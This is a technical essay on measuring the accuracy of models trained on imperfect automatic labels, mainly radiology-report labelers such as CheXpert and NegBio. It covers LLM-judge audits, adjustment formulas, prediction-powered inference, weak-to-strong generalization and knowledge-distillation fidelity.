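Test makers still differ in how they use retests. *Multicenter evaluation of the multiplex polymerase chain reaction QIAstat-Dx Meningitis/Encephalitis Panel* covers a test for infections of the brain and its lining. The evaluators retested samples with disputed results and then reported that agreement on positives had "improved to 95.3%". *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel*, which covers a test of joint fluid, describes the retests but does not adjust the performance figures for them, which avoids the bias.

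Discrepant analysis would be even more misleading for a student trained on a labeler, because the student agrees with most of the labeler's errors. In the pleural effusion example, treating all 19,600 agreements as correct would put the student's accuracy at 99.0% instead of 91.2%.

### The string matcher and the model judge

Khanmohammadi and colleagues had far too many answers from their five models to check by hand, so they had a language model, gpt-5-mini, judge each one against the official answer. To check this judge on closed questions, such as multiple-choice and yes-or-no, they used a string matcher, a rule-based program that compares the wording of an answer with that of the official one. The two agreed on 97.9% of 128,613 answers.

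That left 2,682 disagreements. One of the paper's authors, who is not a medical expert, reviewed 150 of them and found the judge right in 91.3%. Khanmohammadi and colleagues then projected the remaining 8.7% onto all the disagreements:

8.7% × 2,682 / 128,613 = 0.18%

They conclude that the judge is wrong on 0.18% of closed questions and that its accuracy is "at least 99.8%".

This projection assumes that the judge made no errors on the 125,931 answers where it agreed with the matcher. Any errors there would add to the total, so 0.18% is an estimate of the judge's minimum error rate, and 99.8% is the highest accuracy the audit supports. If the judge and the matcher were both wrong on 1% of these answers, the judge's error rate would be about 1.2%, more than six times the published figure.

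Whether the judge and the matcher are likely to make the same errors depends on what counts as an error. They probably share few errors in deciding whether an answer matches the official one, because a rule that compares "yes" with "yes" has little in common with a language model, and neither program learned from the other. But both rely on the official answer, so when it is wrong, both can mark a medically correct answer as incorrect.

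Checking a sample of the agreements would have tested the assumption. If the author had checked 300 and found no errors, the shared error rate would probably be below 1%. Showing that it is below 0.18% would take about 1,700 agreements without an error.

The sample of disagreements also needed weights, because it drew roughly equal numbers from three datasets that contributed very different numbers of disagreements. The SLAKE dataset supplied 49 of the 150 reviewed answers but only about 14% of all disagreements, and the judge was right on all 49. Weighting the datasets by their actual disagreements would raise the projected error rate to between 0.21% and 0.25%. This change is small in absolute terms, but anyone who has the counts can make the correction.

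Khanmohammadi and colleagues used a better design for free-form answers, where string matching does not work. They sampled 100 answers that the judge had marked correct and 100 that it had marked incorrect, and the author labelled them without seeing the judge's verdicts. The author agreed with 99 of the 100 positive verdicts and 94 of the 100 negative ones. Because the sample covers both kinds of verdict, it can support an estimate for the whole collection. On PATH-VQA, a dataset of questions about pathology images, the judge had marked only 17.9% of the free-form answers correct. Weighting the author's labels by how often the judge gave each verdict on that dataset raises the estimate to 22.5%. The judge was therefore too strict, which could not be seen from the 96% agreement in that dataset's sample.

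### Adjusting for a labeler of known accuracy

If someone has already measured the labeler's sensitivity and specificity, it may seem possible to calculate the student's accuracy without more expert labels. Medical statisticians have formulas for this. Suppose a new test and an imperfect reference both classify N patients. Let a be the number positive on both, b the number positive only on the new test, c the number positive only on the reference, and d the number negative on both. If the reference has sensitivity Sn and specificity Sp, the formulas of Staquet and colleagues estimate the new test's performance as

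sensitivity = [(a + b) × Sp − b] / [a + c − N × (1 − Sp)]

specificity = [(c + d) × Sn − c] / [N × Sn − (a + c)]

Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2021), in *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard*, apply them to a test for precancerous cells in 261 patients with HIV. The reference was a biopsy with a sensitivity of 0.74 and a specificity of 0.91, and the counts were a = 40, b = 22, c = 22 and d = 177. Compared directly with the biopsy, the test appears to have a sensitivity of 40 / 62, or 0.65. The adjusted figure is

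(62 × 0.91 − 22) / (62 − 261 × 0.09) = 34.4 / 38.5 = 0.89

The adjusted specificity is 0.96, up from 0.89. Another published formula, by Brenner, moves the sensitivity in the opposite direction, to 0.50. A clinic might reject a test based on Brenner's formula but accept it based on Staquet's.

Umemneku Chikere and colleagues compared Staquet's and Brenner's formulas on simulated data with known answers. Staquet's formulas gave the right answers when the two tests' errors were independent given the patient's true condition, while Brenner's sensitivities were consistently too low. Many chest X-ray findings occur in fewer than 10% of patients. At that prevalence, or above 90%, Staquet's formulas became unstable and sometimes produced sensitivities above one or below zero.

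When the two tests tended to make the same errors, both methods failed. In one simulation, the new test had a sensitivity and specificity of 0.8, and the reference had 0.9 for both. The covariance between their results was 0.05 both among patients with the condition and among those without it, which is a moderate overlap because the highest possible covariance was 0.08. If 30% of patients have the condition, Staquet's formula should give a sensitivity of about 1.01 for a test whose true sensitivity is 0.8.

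A student and its labeler are an extreme case of this, because training rewards the student for repeating the labeler's errors. In the earlier pneumothorax example, the labeler misses 10 of 100 cases (a sensitivity of 0.90) and wrongly flags 45 of the other 900 reports (a specificity of 0.95). The table applies Staquet's formula to three possible students.

| Student | True sensitivity | Compared directly with the labeler | Adjusted |
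|---|---|---|---|
| Errors independent of the labeler's | 88% | 60% | 88% |
| Repeats 10 of the labeler's 55 errors | 88% | 65% | 97% |
| Exact copy of the labeler | 90% | 100% | 151% |

The first two students both miss 12 cases and raise 23 false alarms, so they are equally accurate. They differ only in how many of their errors the labeler shares. For the exact copy, the formula gives an impossible result, so the user can at least tell that something is wrong. The student that repeats ten errors is more likely to mislead because its result, 97%, is believable. The formula treats agreement beyond what independent errors would produce as evidence that the student is right, but here some of that agreement comes from copying the labeler's errors.

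Latent-class models estimate every test's accuracy at once, without a reference of known accuracy. They treat the true condition as an unobserved (latent) variable that determines how likely each test is to be positive. *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* (Menten and Lesaffre, 2015) describes a basic version, which assumes that all the tests measure the same condition and that their errors are independent once the condition is known. A student trained on the labeler's output violates the independence assumption, and the near-perfect agreement between the two would probably lead to high accuracy estimates for both.

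Two programs also provide too little data to estimate the model. Comparing their yes-or-no outputs gives only three independent proportions, but the model has five unknowns: two sensitivities, two specificities and how common the finding is. Estimating them all would require more programs or outside information. Other latent-class models allow for correlated errors, but a review by Umemneku Chikere and colleagues reports that models with different assumptions about the correlation can fit the same data well and still give different accuracy estimates. The FDA recommends reporting results from a range of models.

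### Reporting percent agreement

A comparison with no expert labels and no trustworthy adjustment can only be reported as agreement. The FDA advises makers of medical tests not to use "sensitivity" and "specificity" when they compare a new test with anything other than a reference standard. The calculations stay the same, but the results are called "positive percent agreement" and "negative percent agreement". In the FDA's example, the new test is positive for 40 of the 44 patients who are positive on the older test, so its positive percent agreement is 90.9%, but its true sensitivity is 86.3%.

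The guidance, which is not legally binding, also asks for the full table of counts, a description of the older test and confidence intervals. Reports should also state the direction of the comparison, because the result depends on it. In the other direction, the older test is positive for 40 of the 45 patients who test positive on the new one, or 88.9%.

The FDA prefers these two rates to overall agreement, and illustrates why with two tests that each agree with an older test on 96.5% of 572 patients. The first has a positive percent agreement of 67.8%, because most of its disagreements are patients who tested positive on the older test and negative on the new one. The second has a positive percent agreement of 97.6%, because most of its disagreements are in the other direction.

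Under the same convention, a paper that scores a student against its labeler would report that the student labelled 98% of the labeler's pneumothorax positives as positive, not that its recall for pneumothorax was 98%. For results that are neither positive nor negative, the guidance suggests calculating the figures twice, counting these results first as positive and then as negative, instead of discarding them. This may not suit every study, but the gap between the two sets of figures would show how much the conclusion depends on uncertain reports.

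### Prediction-powered inference

Silver labels can still save some expert work. Prediction-powered inference is a method that starts from the result that silver labels give for a large collection and corrects it using a small random sample with expert labels:

estimate = average silver value in the whole collection + average of (expert value − silver value) in the sample

Here a value is 1 for a positive label and 0 otherwise. The correction removes the labeler's bias whatever causes its errors, so the method requires no assumption that these errors are independent. The expert sample must still be drawn at random from the same collection.

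Suppose a labeler marks 8.0% of 100,000 reports as positive for edema. Experts label 500 of these reports and find edema in 50, or 10.0%. The labeler marked 41 of the same 500 as positive, or 8.2%, because it missed 14 cases and wrongly marked five other reports. Adding the difference of 1.8 percentage points to 8.0% gives a corrected estimate of 9.8%, with a 95% interval of 8.1% to 11.5%. The expert labels alone would have given 10.0%, with an interval of 7.4% to 12.6%. Without the labeler, experts would have had to label about 1,180 reports to get an interval as narrow as the corrected one.

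The saving depends on how closely silver values track expert values. If silver labels are plentiful and the evaluator gives them the best possible weight, n expert labels are worth

n / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the two values. At a correlation of 0.5, 300 expert labels do the work of 400. At 0.9, they do the work of about 1,580.

Estimating a student's accuracy is harder than estimating how common edema is. The expert value is now 1 if the student is right, and the silver value is 1 if the student agrees with the labeler. With only two possible labels, and with the same letters as before for the shares of items (r for both right, i for inherited errors, c for corrections, e for new errors),

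ρ² = (re − ci)² / [(r + c)(i + e)(r + i)(c + e)]

If the labeler is no more accurate than the student, corrections are at least as common as new errors. As long as agreement with the labeler is a good sign that the student is right, the numerator is then at most r²e² and the denominator at least 2r²e², so ρ² cannot exceed one half. The silver labels can therefore replace at most half of the expert labels, because a disagreement is weak evidence that the student is wrong when the student is right in at least half of the disagreements. Replacing more than half requires a labeler that is more accurate than the student, which leaves less reason to prefer the student.

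The saving is much smaller for a student that closely copies its labeler. In the pleural effusion example, ρ² is about 0.04, so 400 random expert labels plus all the silver ones would be about as useful as 416 expert labels. With a labeler that is 72% accurate and a student that agrees with it on 99.8% of items, ρ² is about 0.0001, and the silver labels save nothing because they match the student's labels almost everywhere, including on nearly all of its errors.

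## What a student learns from a labeler's mistakes

A student model sometimes corrects its labeler's errors, even though training rewards it for repeating them. This usually happens because copying the error would have made it harder to match the labels of many similar items.

### Isolated and regular errors

Suppose the training data contain 1,000 sentences that report an enlarged heart in nearly the same words. The labeler marks 990 of them positive for cardiomegaly and leaves ten blank because the radiologist misspelled the word. If the student treats all 1,000 sentences alike, it has to give them all the same label. "Positive" matches the labeler's output on 990 sentences and "blank" matches on only ten, so training favours "positive", and the student correctly labels the ten sentences that the labeler missed.

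Now suppose the labeler leaves 300 of the sentences blank because they use a wording that is missing from its phrase list. The student learns this error because it is regular. The wording distinguishes these sentences from the other 700, so the student can learn to leave them blank and still match the labeler on the rest.

Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) turned the idea into a theorem in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. ("Weak-to-strong generalization" means that a student outperforms the weaker system that labelled its training data.) Two sentences are neighbours if, for example, one paraphrases the other. The theorem assumes that, among sentences with the same true label, the mislabelled ones have plenty of correctly labelled neighbours. More precisely, if a sizeable group makes up a share s of the mislabelled sentences, its neighbours include more than a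 share k × s of the correctly labelled ones, for some constant k.

In the simplest case, the student always gives neighbours the same label. If it is wrong on a share s of the labeler's errors, it must then also be wrong on their neighbours, which the labeler got right:

new errors ≥ (1 − α) × k × s

With α = 0.1 and k = 0.5, a student that repeated all of the labeler's errors would make new errors on at least 45% of the sentences. A student that repeated half of them would disagree with the labeler on at least 27.5% of the sentences, including the 5% where it corrected the labeler. A student that corrected all of them would disagree on only 10%. A student of this kind therefore agrees with the labeler most when it labels every sentence correctly. The full theorem covers more realistic students, which give most sentences the same label as most of their neighbours.

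None of this helps when the neighbours of a mislabelled sentence are mislabelled too, because k is then close to zero. *Noise-Aware Framework for Correcting Corrupted Labels* (2026) describes the same weakness in Docta, a tool that repairs labels by comparing each item with its neighbours. When many labels are wrong, Docta can spread the errors instead of removing them.

Whether an error is isolated also depends on the student. Lang and colleagues give the example of a labeler that marks a document as positive if it contains "incredible" and negative if it contains "horrible". A student whose only input is which words occur can put all its weight on those two words and match the labeler perfectly, including its errors. A simple classifier built on SentenceBERT, a network pretrained to represent sentence meaning, did better than the rules on the documents the rules covered and reasonably well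 on the rest.

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, reach a similar result for linear students, whose output is a weighted sum of fixed features. They split the labeler's error into a part that the student's features can represent and a part they cannot. In the basic case, the student inherits all of the first part and none of the second. Labelers with the same average squared error of 5 can therefore produce students with errors of 3 or 6, depending on which part is larger.

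### What the CheXbert student corrected and what it copied

The student that Smit and colleagues trained only on CheXpert's labels matched the labeler closely, with an F1 of 0.977. Its score against a radiologist's labels on the Boston reports was only slightly higher than the labeler's (0.755 versus 0.743, with overlapping intervals).

The paper's appendix also compares how many of the Boston set's 9,618 labels (14 findings per report) each system got right. The table gives the differences by true label. CheXbert is the final model, which Smit and colleagues trained further on expert labels.

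| Difference in correct labels | Blank | Positive | Negative | Uncertain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labeler-only student minus labeler | 0 | −22 | +14 | +16 | **+8** |
| CheXbert minus labeler | +29 | +11 | +45 | +46 | **+131** |
| CheXbert minus a second radiologist | +56 | +56 | +9 | −3 | **+118** |

The labeler-only student got eight more labels right than the labeler, a difference of less than 0.1% of the total. The appendix does not give corrections and new errors separately, so the student could have corrected eight of the labeler's errors and made no new ones, or corrected 208 and made 200 new ones.

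The student recognised more denials and doubts than the labeler did but missed 22 more true positives. The labeler marks a mention as positive unless a rule matches, so it rarely mislabels a plain positive statement but overlooks denials and doubts that its rules do not cover. The student was evidently less likely to label a mention positive, which led to both its gains and its additional misses.

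In one sentence from the Stanford reports, the radiologist wrote that an opacity "may represent" edema "versus infection". No rule matched, so the labeler marked edema "positive", while the student correctly marked it "uncertain". Another sentence described "acute and/or chronic pulmonary edema", and the student again marked edema "uncertain". This was a new error, since the radiologist was sure of the edema and unsure only of how long the patient had had it. Smit and colleagues suspect that "and/or" caused the error.

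The student also recognised the misspellings "cariomegaly" and "mediastnium". BERT breaks unfamiliar words into fragments, so a misspelled word probably still resembles the correct one. Such misspellings are rare, and the labeler gives the right label to thousands of otherwise similar sentences.

The errors the student inherited look more regular. Like the labeler, it left "Heart is mildly enlarged" blank for cardiomegaly. Both marked "interval removal of PICC lines" (catheters that run from the arm to a large vein near the heart) as positive for support devices, and "pneumonia is completely resolved" as positive for pneumonia. Both also missed a jugular introducer, a tube in a neck vein, which was not on the labeler's list of devices. The labeler presumably makes these mistakes nearly every time the wording comes up, so the student would have seen few correct labels for it in training.

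When the labeler has no rule for a phrase, the student may correct the labeler's error or repeat it. The student correctly marked consolidation as uncertain in a sentence saying it "cannot be entirely excluded", but repeated the labeler's "positive" in one saying it "would be impossible to exclude". It may have got the first right because the wording is closer to "cannot exclude", which the labeler has a rule for, but this is a guess from two sentences. Smit and colleagues selected all these examples themselves and call their explanations speculative. A proper test would sort a labeler's errors into isolated and regular ones before training, then count how many of each the student corrected.

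### Adding a small set of expert labels

Smit and colleagues then trained the student on the 1,000 Stanford reports that two radiologists had labelled, holding out a quarter to choose the best version. They also tried back-translation, which means translating each report into German and back to get a reworded copy with the same labels. All the scores below are for the Boston reports.

| Model | Training labels | F1 |
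|---|---|---|
| BERT | expert | 0.705 |
| CheXpert labeler | none (rules) | 0.743 |
| BERT | labeler | 0.755 |
| BlueBERT | expert, with back-translation | 0.770 |
| BERT | labeler, then expert | 0.775 |
| BERT | labeler, then expert, with back-translation | 0.795 |
| CheXbert (BlueBERT) | labeler, then expert, with back-translation | 0.798 |
| Second radiologist | | 0.805 |

BlueBERT is a version of BERT trained further on medical papers and hospital notes. CheXbert's lead over the labeler is 0.055, with an interval of 0.039 to 0.070, so it is better established than the lead of the student trained only on the labeler's output, which is not well established. The biggest gains were on pneumonia (0.151) and fracture (0.120). CheXbert also correctly labelled all the examples of inherited errors quoted above, including the removed PICC lines.

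CheXbert's F1 was 0.007 lower than the second radiologist's, but CheXbert got 118 more labels right. This F1 averages over positive, negative and uncertain labels, so the 56 additional correct blanks count only indirectly. It also gives rare findings as much weight as common ones.

A German study found a much larger effect. In *Transformer-based structuring of free-text radiology report databases* (2023), Nowak, Biesner and colleagues wrote rules for six findings in chest X-ray reports from intensive care and trained BERT students on the rules' labels for 81,961 reports. Two trained research assistants, supervised by a radiology resident, labelled 18,000 reports by hand. The table gives F1 in percent for a student pre-trained on the hospital's own reports. The test set was 1,800 of the hand-labelled reports, kept out of all training.

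| Finding | Rules | Student: rule labels only | Student: rule labels, then 500 expert labels | Student: 500 expert labels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misplaced central venous catheter | 36.9 | 38.1 | 73.6 | 33.3 |
| Correctly placed catheter | 67.0 | 67.9 | 92.2 | 81.7 |
| Infiltrates (patches of dense lung) | 69.7 | 69.2 | 90.3 | 79.4 |
| Pneumothorax | 87.8 | 87.0 | 91.2 | 44.9 |
| Congestion | 94.3 | 94.2 | 97.5 | 94.2 |
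| Pleural effusion | 95.0 | 94.7 | 97.9 | 92.1 |
| **Average** | **75.1** | **75.2** | **90.4** | **70.9** |

The student trained only on the rules' labels stayed within about one point of the rules on every finding, including those the rules handled badly. This is consistent with most of the rules' errors being regular. Adding 500 expert labels, which took about five and a half hours to make, raised the average by 15 points. The expert labels alone were not enough, so the student must also have learned something useful from the rules.

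The same assistants labelled the training and test reports, so part of the gain may come from the student learning their habits, as with CheXpert++. But their labels agreed closely with the resident's (average F1 of about 93%), so those habits are unlikely to explain most of the 15-point gain. The benefit of the rules also shrank quickly as expert labels were added. With 2,000 expert labels, students scored 91.8 with the rules' labels and 91.4 without them, not a significant difference. A hospital that can spend about 22 hours on labelling may therefore not need to write rules.

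CheXbert gained less from expert labels (0.02 before back-translation). Its expert labels came from Stanford and its test reports from Boston, while Nowak and colleagues trained and tested on one hospital's reports. The German rules also had more room for improvement on the catheters and infiltrates.

### Llama 3.1 and NegBio

A large language model may encode more about radiology reports than the rules do, even before it is trained on the rules' labels. In *Enhancing Disease Detection in Radiology Reports Through Fine-tuning Lightweight LLM*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3.1-8B, a fairly small open model, on labels from NegBio. They compared the model and NegBio with the labels that a radiologist and another expert agreed on for 100 Boston reports. The last two columns below follow from the published precision and recall.

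| System | NegBio-labelled reports in training | Precision | Recall | F1 | Misses per 100 true findings | False alarms per 100 true findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0 | 0.46 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 35 | 76 |
| Llama | 1,500 | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 33 | 59 |
| Llama | 3,000 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 28 | 44 |
| Llama | 4,500 | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 41 | 27 |
| NegBio | | 0.82 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 49 | 11 |
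| GPT-4o | | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 11 | 18 |

Llama's F1 peaked at 0.67, above NegBio's 0.63, and then fell. Wei and colleagues conclude that Llama had begun to overfit NegBio's labels. They did not measure how often Llama and NegBio agreed, but the scores are consistent with this conclusion because NegBio has high precision and low recall, and Llama's precision rose and its recall dropped between 3,000 and 4,500 reports.

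The student, Llama, surpassed its teacher, NegBio, in F1 but not in accuracy. At its peak F1, Llama made about 72 errors for every 100 true findings, compared with about 60 for NegBio. It found many more of the diseases but raised four times as many false alarms. Further training lowered its F1 but also reduced its errors to about 68 per 100 true findings. Llama at its peak is the better choice for finding every possible case of pneumonia, while NegBio is better for keeping wrong labels to a minimum.

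The peak is uncertain. A difference of 0.03 or 0.04 on 100 reports could be chance, and every training set also contained twice as many reports from a related task, labelled by GPT-4o. The paper's peak at "9,000 samples" therefore includes only 3,000 with NegBio's labels. In another experiment, Wei and colleagues trained on 100,000 Boston reports with a learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the model) one thirtieth as large, and F1 reached 0.68. A large number of NegBio labels is evidently not harmful in itself, and the effect also depends on how strongly training adjusts the model to fit them.

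### Two recent studies with different results

*Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) counts corrections and new errors separately. In its system, language models write a rulebook in plain English based on examples with known answers, and GPT-4.1-mini applies it. A much smaller student model then learns from GPT-4.1-mini's explanations and labels. Finally, reinforcement learning rewards the student for correct answers. The tasks are to decide whether a contract supports a statement, whether a conference accepted a paper, given its reviews, and whether a patient returned to hospital.

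| Task | Training stage | Agreement with rulebook | Corrections | New errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts | copying | 89.9% | 5.9% | 3.1% |
| Contracts | after reinforcement learning | 84.6% | 10.2% | 4.4% |
| Paper reviews | copying | 89.0% | 7.2% | 3.8% |
| Paper reviews | after reinforcement learning | 89.5% | 7.0% | 3.5% |
| Hospital readmission | copying | 86.5% | 6.8% | 6.7% |
| Hospital readmission | after reinforcement learning | 87.1% | 8.7% | 4.2% |

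On hospital readmission, the student matched the rulebook's accuracy after learning to copy it, and was 4.5 percentage points more accurate than the rulebook after reinforcement learning. Its agreement rate hardly changed, from 86.5% to 87.1%, so nobody could have detected the improvement from agreement alone. On the 1,000 test patients, the student after reinforcement learning corrected 87 of the rulebook's errors and made 42 new ones, a split far more uneven than chance would produce.

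These students learned from the true answers as well as the rulebook. Zhou and colleagues used the true answers to discard every explanation that led to a wrong label, so the student never saw the rulebook's mistakes as training targets. Reinforcement learning then used the true answers again. The results therefore show what a student can do when someone has correct labels for thousands of examples, which most users of a rule-based labeler lack. Even so, the readmission student repeated roughly half or more of the rulebook's errors, based on the rulebook's error rate of 17% to 26%.

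In *Distilling Directional Verification*, Seo and Lim (2026) found that students corrected almost none of their labelers' mistakes. The students learned to name a child of a given parent from labels that larger language models had picked from lists of candidates. Seo and Lim matched each answer to the nearest name on a fixed list, and by this measure students reproduced more than 97% of the labels on average. A student trained on labels that were 53.6% correct answered 53.1% of questions correctly, and one trained on labels that were 90.7% correct reached 88.9%. The pattern held for labels chosen at random (14.1% of labels correct, 13.9% of answers) and for entirely correct labels (100% and 98.9%).

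These errors are about as isolated as errors can be, but isolation alone is not enough for a student to correct them. Apart from shared surnames, the name of one person's child gives no information about the name of another's. The student therefore has no similar, correctly labelled examples to outweigh a wrong label, and can only memorise it. Seo and Lim also tested the students on their training questions, whereas CheXpert++ made nearly all its corrections on sentences it had not trained on. The family study shows that students can memorise wrong labels very well, but it is weak evidence about how they would label new text.

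### Choices that favour corrections

Pretraining, the general training a student receives before it sees the labeler's output, can supply knowledge that the labeler lacks. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) shows in a theoretical model that a student can learn the easy features of a task from its teacher and rely on pretraining for harder ones that the teacher cannot capture. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026) finds that students built from random features can smooth out a teacher's random variation but cannot recover anything the teacher could not represent.

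Pretraining seems to help a student use correct labels more than it protects the student from wrong ones. Nowak and colleagues compared a public medical BERT with one they had pretrained on their own hospital's reports. Trained only on the rules' labels, the two scored 75.0 and 75.2. With 500 expert labels added, they scored 86.9 and 90.4. The effect of the choice of medical text is also hard to predict. Of the students that Smit and colleagues trained only on expert labels, BlueBERT scored 0.741 and ordinary BERT 0.705, but two other medical versions scored 0.616 and 0.677.

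Stopping training early can help because a student tends to learn the broad pattern in the labels before it learns the exceptions. Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, analyse a teacher that recognises only easy signals and guesses on items that contain only hard ones. A stronger student can learn the hard signals from items that contain both kinds, because the teacher labels those correctly. With plenty of data, the student came close to zero error on new items while still disagreeing with a good part of its training labels. When they trained it until it fitted every label, its error rose back to roughly the teacher's level. With less data, a student could sometimes fit all the labels without harm.

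The proof requires items with both signals to be much more common than items with only the hard one. For X-ray reports, this would mean that a phrase missing from the labeler's list, such as "heart is mildly enlarged", usually appears with a listed one, such as "cardiomegaly". Radiologists have little reason to say the same thing twice, so the condition probably fails for many phrases. A rule-based labeler's mistakes are also harder for a student to correct than those of the teacher in the proof, because the labeler gives the same wrong answer every time, while the teacher guesses.

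The labeler's own outputs cannot show when to stop training the student. Smit and colleagues chose the version of their labeler-only student that best matched the labeler on held-back reports, and trained it for eight passes instead of the usual two to four because the match was slightly better. This is a sensible way to copy the labeler faithfully, but it selects against students that correct the labeler's mistakes. Expert labels held back from training would be a better guide, and the best stopping point may differ by finding. In the random-feature analysis, different targets could need different stopping times, and sometimes no single time suited them all.

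Expert labels have the strongest support of the three. Using them only to filter out wrong silver labels tends to remove difficult items, because those are often the ones a labeler gets wrong. In *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) experimented on mathematics problems and found that simply discarding wrong labels can lower the quality of the remaining questions and leave the student worse at hard ones. Correcting the labels instead, as in the German study, keeps those items in the training data.

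### Signs that a student is copying errors

A student that copies its labeler's regular errors tends to have the same strengths and weaknesses as the labeler. In the German study, the student scored as badly as the rules on misplaced catheters and as well as they did on effusions. In the Llama study, the student's precision and recall moved towards NegBio's as training continued. Checking for this pattern requires some expert labels, with results broken down by finding and type of error, because an average can hide it.

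Anyone who knows the labeler's rules can also write sentences that test for gaps in them. For the CheXpert labeler, these might describe a device that the surgeon has removed, an infection that has cleared up, or an enlarged heart in words that are not on the labeler's list. The right answers are obvious, so the test needs little expert time. A student that gives the labeler's wrong answer to most of these sentences has learned to repeat the labeler's mistakes. The test does not measure how common these errors are in real reports, and it covers only gaps that someone has thought of.

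A student model can be confident in a wrong label. Some programs look for labeling errors by training a model on the labels and flagging items where its prediction disagrees with them. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of 400,000 document labels, found that this fails when errors are frequent and systematic, because the model learns the wrong convention and becomes confident in it. The same problem limits any procedure that sends experts only the items a student is least sure about, as McDermott and colleagues did with CheXpert++, because the experts would never see systematic errors that the student had copied with confidence.

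More unlabelled text does not help either. Li and Cai construct two cases in which the labeler's outputs are the same, the student's outputs are the same, and only the true answers differ. In the first case, the labeler's average squared error is 3.25 and the student's is 4.25, so training made the error worse. In the second, the errors are 11.25 and 8.25, so training reduced it. Every comparison between student and labeler, including the agreement rate, is the same in both cases, so distinguishing them requires labels from a more reliable source.

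## When departing from the teacher goes with better results

In distillation, one model (the student) learns from the outputs of another (the teacher). The teacher is usually a neural network rather than a set of hand-written rules, and researchers usually know the true answers, so they can measure the student's fidelity to the teacher separately from its accuracy. Some researchers have found that students that matched their teachers less closely were more accurate. A theorem also guarantees that, under certain conditions, a student that fails to fit its teacher's labels will improve on them, but a student of a rule-based labeler may not meet those conditions.

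### Students that fail to match their teachers

Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, trained students on their teachers' probabilities, without any true labels. In the easiest case, the teacher had learned to read handwritten digits from 200 examples and was 84% to 86% accurate. A student of the same design learned from the teacher's outputs on 60,000 digits and up to about 700,000 other handwritten characters. It agreed with the teacher on more than 99% of test images and matched its accuracy to within random variation between runs.

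On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, agreement between student and teacher was much lower. It stayed far below 99%, even though the two had the same design and the student could in principle have matched the teacher exactly. With a small training set, the student was more accurate than its teacher, which required disagreeing with it on some images. As Stanton and colleagues added artificial images labelled by the teacher, the student's agreement rose and its accuracy fell towards the teacher's.

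The result changed when the teacher was the combined output of three networks, which is more accurate than a single network. Agreement and accuracy then rose together, because a student that disagrees with a much more accurate teacher is usually wrong. Fidelity therefore matters more when the teacher is more accurate than the student could become without it. This can be true of a rule-based labeler when expert labels are scarce. In the German study of intensive-care reports, for example, the rules were more accurate than a student trained on 500 expert labels alone.

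Stanton and colleagues tried several ways of altering the training images and found that, even with a better teacher, the methods that gave the best accuracy were not the ones that gave the best fidelity. They also ruled out the student's size as the main reason for the poor match, since students with the same design as their teachers had the same problem. Part of the problem was the training itself, because the students did not fully match their teachers even on the training images.

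Agreement can also be high without any copying. Stanton and colleagues give the example of three independently trained models with accuracies of 55%, 75% and 95%. The first and third can agree on at most 60% of items, while the second and third must agree on at least 70%. They trained a second student in the same way on a different teacher to separate copying from shared accuracy. If both students agree with the first teacher equally often, the agreement comes from their accuracy, not from copying.

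### Systematic departures

In *On student-teacher deviations in distillation*, Nagarajan, Menon and colleagues (2023) compared the probabilities that teacher and student gave to the teacher's most likely label on individual examples. In most of the more than 20 combinations of model and dataset they tested, the student exaggerated the teacher's confidence. On images, the student was usually even less confident than the teacher where the teacher's confidence was low, while on text it was often even more confident where the teacher's confidence was high.

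Nagarajan and colleagues trace this to gradient descent, the standard training method, which adjusts a model in many small steps and learns the strongest patterns in the data first. Suppose a teacher stops training after it has learned 90% of a strong pattern and 50% of a weak one. A student that trains for the same time on the teacher's outputs learns 90% of the teacher's 90%, or 81%, and 50% of its 50%, or 25%. When the teacher had learned 81% of the strong pattern, it had already learned 39% of the weak one, so the student relies more on the strong pattern than the teacher did at that stage. They proved this effect for linear regression and observed it in small neural networks.

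Favoring strong patterns over weak ones helps if the weak ones are mostly noise and hurts if they carry real information. Nagarajan and colleagues conclude that a mismatch between student and teacher can help, provided it "is not arbitrary". Their results do not transfer directly to a rule-based labeler, because it gives no probabilities for a student to exaggerate and its mistakes may follow strong patterns.

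*On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) studied student language models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on 19 tasks. It measured how much students agreed with the teacher on final answers and how much the wording of their reasoning overlapped with the teacher's. The table gives the range of rank correlations between these measures and student performance, where 1 would mean that the more faithful student always did better.

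| Measure of fidelity | Tasks | Correlation with performance |
|---|---|---|
| Same final answer | 6 in mathematics | −0.63 to −0.09 |
| Same final answer | 8 in common-sense reasoning | −0.32 to 0.21 |
| Similar reasoning | 6 in mathematics | −0.25 to 0.01 |
| Similar reasoning | 5 in following instructions | −0.13 to 0.30 |

Only two of these correlations were clearly different from zero, and both were negative correlations for final answers in mathematics. This is evidence against using fidelity to predict which student will do best, but only weak evidence that departing from the teacher helps. Performance here seems to mean the improvement from distillation, which depended heavily on the student's size. In mathematics, the smallest Qwen student gained 10.4% over ordinary training and the largest gained 0.2%. Agreement with the teacher also varied with size, so correlations that pool students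 of different sizes cannot isolate the effect of agreement.

### The misfit theorem

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved that under certain conditions a student improves on its labeler by at least its misfit, the error that remains between the trained student and the labels it learned from. The theorem applies to numerical answers and squared error:

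student's error ≤ labeler's error − misfit

The student's error is the average squared difference between its answers and the truth. The labeler's error is the average squared difference between the labels and the truth, and the misfit is the average squared difference between the student's answers and the labels. The three main conditions are that the student fits the labels as closely as any permitted student could, that the set of permitted students is convex (a weighted average of any two permitted students is also permitted), and that the truth is in that set.

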